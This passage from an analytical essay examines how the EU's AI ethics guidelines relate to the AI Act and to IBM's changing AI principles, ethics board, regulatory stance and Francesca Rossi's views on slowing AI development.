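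About half the members still came from industry, so the companies cannot have opposed every ban on principle. Perhaps they minded a ban less in advice to governments than in a document addressed to themselves. Access Now's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* welcomed the proposed ban but objected that the Recommendations mainly aimed to get as much AI into use as quickly as possible. Pachl later called the section on regulation "rather watered-down".

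In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI, a discussion document that comes before a proposal for a law. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, complained that the Commission had neither waited for the group's final results nor sent members a copy. They concluded that the few ethicists had been a "fig leaf". Yet they praised the Commission's plan for binding law requiring high-risk systems to be checked before sale. Their complaint is also hard to reconcile with the idea that industry steered EU policy through the HLEG, because controlling the group would have mattered less if the Commission ignored it.

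The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years after the Guidelines, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The Act covers Metzinger and Bergmann's four subjects very unevenly.

| Proposed red line | The group's Recommendations, June 2019 | The AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | Ban on mass-scale scoring | Ban on social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harmful treatment in an unrelated context |
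| Identification by facial recognition | Stronger limits on biometrics | Ban on live identification by police in public places, with exceptions; ban on untargeted scraping of face images |
| Covert AI | Possible rules on AI systems identifying themselves | No general ban, but a duty to inform people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious |
| Autonomous weapons | Exploration of binding rules, as for all the critical concerns | No rule, because the Act excludes military systems |

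A guide from the Council of Europe lists prohibitions beyond these four, including some uses of emotion recognition and of software that predicts who will commit a crime. The bans have gaps. For example, police may still use live facial recognition to look for a kidnapped child or a suspect in certain serious crimes. *Maximizing Fundamental Rights Protections in the AI Act*, a paper by the civil-liberties organisation Liberties, discusses problems with the bans on social scoring and face scraping.

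Metzinger and Coeckelbergh had wondered whether the arms industry was the reason the White Paper did not address autonomous weapons, but they offered no evidence. A more mundane explanation is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the Commission had little room to regulate weapons regardless of what manufacturers wanted.

Legislators list the Guidelines' seven requirements in the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles. They describe the requirements as non-binding ethical principles and recommend them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. Several, including human oversight, data governance, transparency and robustness, also have binding counterparts for high-risk systems. EUobserver reported that the Commission had used only five of the seven in its 2021 proposal, and quoted a footnote in which the Commission dismissed environmental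 and social well-being as "too vague for a legal act".

The strongest version of the ethics-washing charge, that Europe would settle for guidelines instead of law, was wrong. The claim that the Guidelines delayed the AI Act is harder to test, because nobody knows when the Commission would have acted without them. The Act took three years from proposal to adoption, which is not slow by EU standards, since the GDPR took four.

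Companies had other ways to influence the Act, and these may have mattered more than their seats on the HLEG. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes how large technology firms lobbied the Commission to let providers of high-risk systems assess their own systems. The Act allows this for most high-risk systems outside regulated products, though a shortage of qualified outside assessors would also have been a reason to allow it.

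The Act's duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which the National Law Review reported in July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The Act classes scoring applicants for consumer loans as high-risk, so a bank that adopted ALTAI when it came out in July 2020 will have had more than seven years of voluntary self-assessment before the binding duties apply to it.

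## IBM's principles before and after the guidelines

IBM published principles for AI before the HLEG existed and rewrote them after the Guidelines came out. IBM could have influenced the group, or the group IBM, and both could have drawn on the wider debate. Dates can rule out some of these possibilities, but similar wording does little to show which of the others happened, because so many organisations were writing lists of principles at the time. Rossi told the Carnegie Council in 2022 that "everybody was having principles a few years ago".

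### The principles IBM already had

Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, presented a first set of principles at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2017, under the headings purpose, transparency and skills. IBM promised that its "cognitive systems", as it then called AI, would augment human intelligence, and said they "will and should remain within human control". Under skills, IBM's *Cognitive Computing* offered to help students and workers learn to use these systems.

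The better-known version of IBM's principles dates from 24 May 2018, the day before the GDPR began to apply. VentureBeat's *IBM CEO Ginni Rometty calls on developers to embrace responsible AI principles* (2018) reported Rometty's speech at a technology fair in Paris, where she said that AI should augment human intelligence and not replace it, that data belongs to the person who created it, and that AI must be transparent and explainable. These became IBM's Principles for Trust and Transparency. The Commission appointed the HLEG in June, so the group can't have influenced them.

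In the full text of the principle about data, IBM makes clear that the "creator" is its client. If a bank runs its loan records through IBM's software, the bank owns the records and any insights the software draws from them, but the borrowers own nothing under this principle. The text combines ethics with IBM's positions on technology policy. In it, IBM also opposes taxes on automation, laws that require companies to keep data inside a country, and attempts to weaken encryption.

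IBM also had a guide for designers and developers, *Everyday ethics for AI*, which covers accountability, value alignment, explainability, fairness and user data rights. The web version has no date, but the guide is older than the final Guidelines, because IEEE, a professional association of engineers, quoted it in *Ethically Aligned Design*, whose first edition came out in March 2019.

IBM's texts therefore came early enough to influence the group. The closest match in wording concerns the first principle. The Guidelines say that AI should "augment, complement and empower" human skills, and IBM had promised since 2017 to augment human intelligence. But the engineer Douglas Engelbart was writing about augmenting human intellect in 1962, and any member of the group could have proposed the word "augment".

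The seven requirements do not include IBM's most distinctive idea, that clients own their data and insights. Euronews' *EU issues ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence* (2019) lists the requirements as the Commission summarized them, including that citizens should have full control over their own data. If IBM's client is a bank, that requirement protects the bank's borrowers, whereas IBM's principle protects the bank.

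### What IBM claimed in 2019

Martin Jetter, the chairman of IBM Europe, praised the Guidelines on the day they appeared. In a statement quoted by Euronews, he called the approach behind them "a strong example that other countries and regions should follow".

Two months later, Iva Todorova, an IBM executive for government affairs, wrote in *Ethics as a competitive advantage in the booming artificial intelligence industry* (3 June 2019) that the Guidelines "reflect many of IBM's principles and practices around AI" and that IBM had "played an active role in shaping the guidelines" through Rossi's "nomination and participation".

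"Reflect" could mean that the group took something from IBM, or only that the two agree. The remark about shaping does claim influence, but Todorova names no idea or passage that Rossi contributed. The article also has a commercial purpose. It cites a finding by IBM's own research institute that 55 percent of enterprises have security and privacy concerns about using data for AI, and suggests that following the Guidelines could reassure people.

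Critics complained that companies had shaped the text, which IBM proudly acknowledged. Todorova also urged European governments to align their AI strategies with the Guidelines and apply the Guidelines to their own services.

The word "nomination" doesn't establish whether Rossi sat in the group for IBM or in a personal capacity. It suggests that IBM regarded the seat as its own, and Euronews described IBM itself as part of the group. But a company can also encourage an employee to apply as an individual.

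### Four lists compared

After the Guidelines, IBM began to define trustworthy AI by five pillars: explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy. IBM's page defining them is undated, but the company was using them by 2021, when Dobrin and Montgomery, its chief AI officer and chief privacy officer, called them its five "focus areas" in an article about a new World Economic Forum case study of IBM. The case study was out by that autumn. *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* (Green and Lim, 2021) appeared on the Forum's blog on 28 September, and *Responsible Use of Technology* (Ganapini, 2021) summarised the study a week later.

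A later edition of the 2018 principles mentions watsonx, a product line IBM launched in 2023, and still says that the purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence. In its current framework, which is more recent, IBM has replaced "AI" with "technology" in that sentence and has replaced the promise about ownership with "responsible data governance". It has also renamed its ethics board the Responsible Technology Board. The new name was in use by 20 April 2026, the date of the latest update to Clark and Kosinski's *What is AI ethics?*, which the board co-signed.

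| The seven requirements (April 2019) | IBM's principles (May 2018) | IBM's five pillars (by 2021) | IBM's current framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | AI augments human intelligence | No heading | Human agency, an impact dimension |
| Technical robustness and safety | No heading | Robustness | Robustness |
| Privacy and data governance | Clients own their data and insights | Privacy | Privacy |
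| Transparency | AI must be transparent and explainable | Transparency; explainability | Transparency, which now includes explanations |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No heading, but a promise to test for bias | Fairness | Fairness and human value alignment |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No heading | No heading | Societal wellbeing and environmental sustainability, two impact dimensions |
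| Accountability | No heading | No heading | No heading of its own; part of governance |

Three of the Guidelines' seven requirements had no corresponding pillar among the five that IBM was using two years after the Guidelines came out. If the Guidelines had led IBM to rewrite its principles, the effect should appear in those pillars, especially since Rossi, who knew the requirements well, co-chaired IBM's ethics board.

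The most likely reason is that the pillars describe system properties that engineers can test. IBM offers software for each of them, such as AI Fairness 360, which detects bias in data and models, but software can't determine who should be held responsible when a bank wrongly refuses a loan.

Rossi knew that the list was incomplete. In a Fortune interview (Baram, *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics*, 2021), she said that other pillars mattered too, and named accountability, human agency, the effect on the workforce and the wider effect on society. These are close to the three missing requirements, but she did not mention the Guidelines. Her slides for a talk given after April 2021, *AI ethics, governance, and regulation*, present the seven requirements with the EU's proposed AI Act. IBM's principles and pillars come later, under their own heading, and nothing connects them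 to the requirements.

The current framework resembles the Guidelines more closely, though some of the resemblance has other likely sources. Human agency could come from IBM's own 2017 promise about human control. IBM now also wants users to know when they are dealing with an AI system. The group had demanded this, but the AI Act requires it too, and a company is more likely to change its rules for a law than for a voluntary text. Environmental sustainability is the principle most likely to have been borrowed from the Guidelines, since IBM's 2018 principles contain nothing like it, but energy use had become a common criticism of AI long before 2026.

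Under the matching headings, IBM also promises less than the guidelines call for. On environmental sustainability, IBM says technology should be "intentionally efficient" and bring sustainable growth, while the HLEG wanted developers to examine how much energy training consumes. On human agency, IBM doesn't ask that a person be able to intervene. Its account of governance covers internal review, training and software, but not outside audits or redress for people harmed.

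IBM also changed its developer guide, *Everyday Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*. Where the older text referred to criteria for "ethical AI systems", the same sentence in the 2022 edition refers to "trustworthy AI systems". The Guidelines had helped make "trustworthy" the usual word in Europe, and IBM thanks Rossi in the 2022 edition. But Rossi had her own reason to avoid "ethical". She told Fortune that technology itself is neither ethical nor unethical, because ethics concerns the people and organisations around it. The 2022 edition's 18 references include the GDPR and the IEEE's work, but not the Guidelines.

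Neither IBM nor Rossi is known to have credited the Guidelines for any of these changes, so the current framework's resemblance to the seven requirements does not establish that the Guidelines influenced it.

### How IBM reviews a client project

IBM's AI Ethics Board decides whether the company should turn down business because of its principles. Rossi has co-chaired the board since 2019, according to Ganapini, who disclosed working with a team led by Rossi at the time. Her first co-chair was Christina Montgomery, and the current one is Betsy Greytok.

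Rossi described the procedure to the Carnegie Council. A team with a potentially risky AI project for a client first talks to a "focal point", who represents the board in that part of the company. The focal point passes on only the projects that seem risky enough. The whole board then discusses each one and can approve it, approve it with limits on use written into the contract, or refuse it. Rossi said the board might refuse a project because the technology is not good enough, the use is wrong, or the client does not share IBM's values.

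Suppose the bank from the ALTAI example wanted to buy its loan-scoring model from IBM. A focal point would probably send the project to the board, since a wrong score can seriously harm someone. The board might approve the sale on condition that a loan officer makes every final decision. IBM can also refuse to sell, whereas the bank can ignore a bad result from its own ALTAI assessment. The bank could still go to another supplier.

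At first the board mostly discussed problems. IBM later restructured it to make decisions, and filled it with senior people from every division who can carry them out. This gives the board authority, but some members come from the divisions that want the sale. IBM deliberately has no external advisory board. Rossi argues that a company learns more from working with many outside organisations than from a few fixed advisers. But those organisations can't veto a contract, and an applicant the bank refuses can't appeal to the board.

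In a July 2020 interview with Il Sole 24 Ore, *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, Rossi said that IBM does not accept contracts that fall short of its principles. The interviewer asked about a hypothetical case in which data collected without safeguards, for example in China, proved indispensable for a Covid vaccine. She answered that IBM would not take part in a project that broke its principles, though she noted that she did not work in a business unit. She thought researchers could solve medical problems without breaking those principles.

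Rossi told the Carnegie Council that the board refuses "in some cases", but she didn't say how often or give an example. The clearest public sign that IBM will give up revenue is its 2020 withdrawal from general-purpose facial recognition, which Ganapini cites as evidence of the company's commitment.

### Precision regulation

In January 2020, IBM named its policy on AI law the "precision regulation framework". Rometty launched it at Davos along with an in-house think tank, the IBM Policy Lab, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. In the framework, IBM called on companies to appoint an AI ethics official, assess how much harm a system could do, and check it for bias, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *At Davos tech leaders call for AI regulation*.

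IBM's framework would regulate uses of AI according to their risk. The Commission took a similar approach in its White Paper a month later, but a draft of the paper had leaked before Rometty spoke, so IBM's framework was probably not the source.

Rossi explained the policy in the July 2020 interview with Il Sole 24 Ore, published the same month as ALTAI. She said IBM did not oppose regulation. In her view, lawmakers should first define what counts as high risk, and then perhaps regulate only the uses that could seriously affect people's lives, rather than a whole industry. She said self-assessment or standards would be enough for low-risk uses, and gave the HLEG's list as an example of self-assessment.

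Rossi was cautious about binding law even for high-risk uses, where she said it "may make sense" to apply regulation or co-regulation. She worried that laws are inflexible and the technology changes quickly. A year later, Dobrin and Montgomery stated IBM's position more firmly, calling for the "tightest regulatory and policy controls" where the risk of harm to society is greatest.

The interviewer asked Rossi how good intentions would reach small American banks that used biased data to decide who gets a mortgage. She relied largely on the market, saying that IBM's clients ask how it controls such risks, IBM provides tools and explanations, and its competitors have to follow. This may well work when the client cares about the problem. But a biased model harms the applicant, who is not IBM's client and usually doesn't know which company supplied the software. A bank that makes money from a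 biased model has little reason to ask for a better one, which is a good argument for binding law in such cases.

### Rossi on slowing AI down

By the autumn of 2026 the debate had moved on to whether companies should slow the development of AI. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for a slowdown, and President Trump had replied that it would help China. Covato (2026), in *Chi saprà costruire fiducia vincerà la sfida dell'IA*, interviewed Rossi about this for the Italian magazine Formiche on 7 October. Rossi said that safety and competitiveness are not opposing forces that have to be balanced. She expected the real competitive advantage to come from reliable systems that people can trust, not from the most powerful models.

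That prediction suits IBM, which doesn't make any of the most powerful models. It could still be right for the banks and hospitals that IBM supplies, because a hospital gains little from a brilliant system it can't rely on. It is less likely to hold where companies compete to be first, since a laboratory that spends six more months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

Rossi rejected a slowdown more directly in November. At an event covered for the news agency Adnkronos by Pulcini (2026) in *Rallentare lo sviluppo dell'Ai è impossibile, ma si può integrare la governance*, she said that stopping or slowing a global process is impossible because some would agree to it and others would not. According to a longer extract from the report on the aggregator Zazoom (2026), she added that people who want to slow the development of new capabilities treat that development as separate from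 the development of governance. In her view, governance belongs inside the development process.

The practical half of this argument is somewhat persuasive, since a pause that only some companies observe would let the others catch up. But in October Rossi had also told Covato that countries could agree on standards, testing and safety practices, because none of them wants systems that escape control. If countries can agree on standards for that reason, they might also agree to limit the speed of development, although the leading companies would lose much more from a limit than from standards.

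Her second point is harder to reconcile with IBM's own practice. If governance is part of development, some systems will fail their checks and their developers will have to wait or stop. IBM's board has this effect when it refuses a project. Rossi could reply that the board refuses a particular system because of its risks, whereas a general slowdown would also hold back harmless systems.

### Who gains from this position

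Precision regulation and built-in governance are convenient views for IBM because it sells governance tools. The page that sets out its current framework also promotes IBM's consulting on AI governance and watsonx.governance, its software for managing AI risks. In the article where Dobrin and Montgomery call for precision regulation, they also describe IBM as "the partner that businesses need right now" and end by inviting readers to try its factsheet software. IBM would have less to sell if AI development halted, and it would gain customers from a rule requiring documentation and monitoring for every risky system.

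IBM can answer that it accepts binding law for high-risk uses. Such a law would affect its own business, which Rossi told Il Sole 24 Ore includes work in government, banking and health care, where decisions can seriously affect people's lives. This is a good reply to the charge that IBM wants no regulation, but a weaker one to the charge of self-interest, because binding rules for banks and hospitals also increase demand for governance software. A commercial motive doesn't make the policy wrong, and the EU chose a broadly similar one in the AI Act. But IBM's support for rules that its clients will pay it to help them follow is little evidence that it would accept a rule banning one of its own products.
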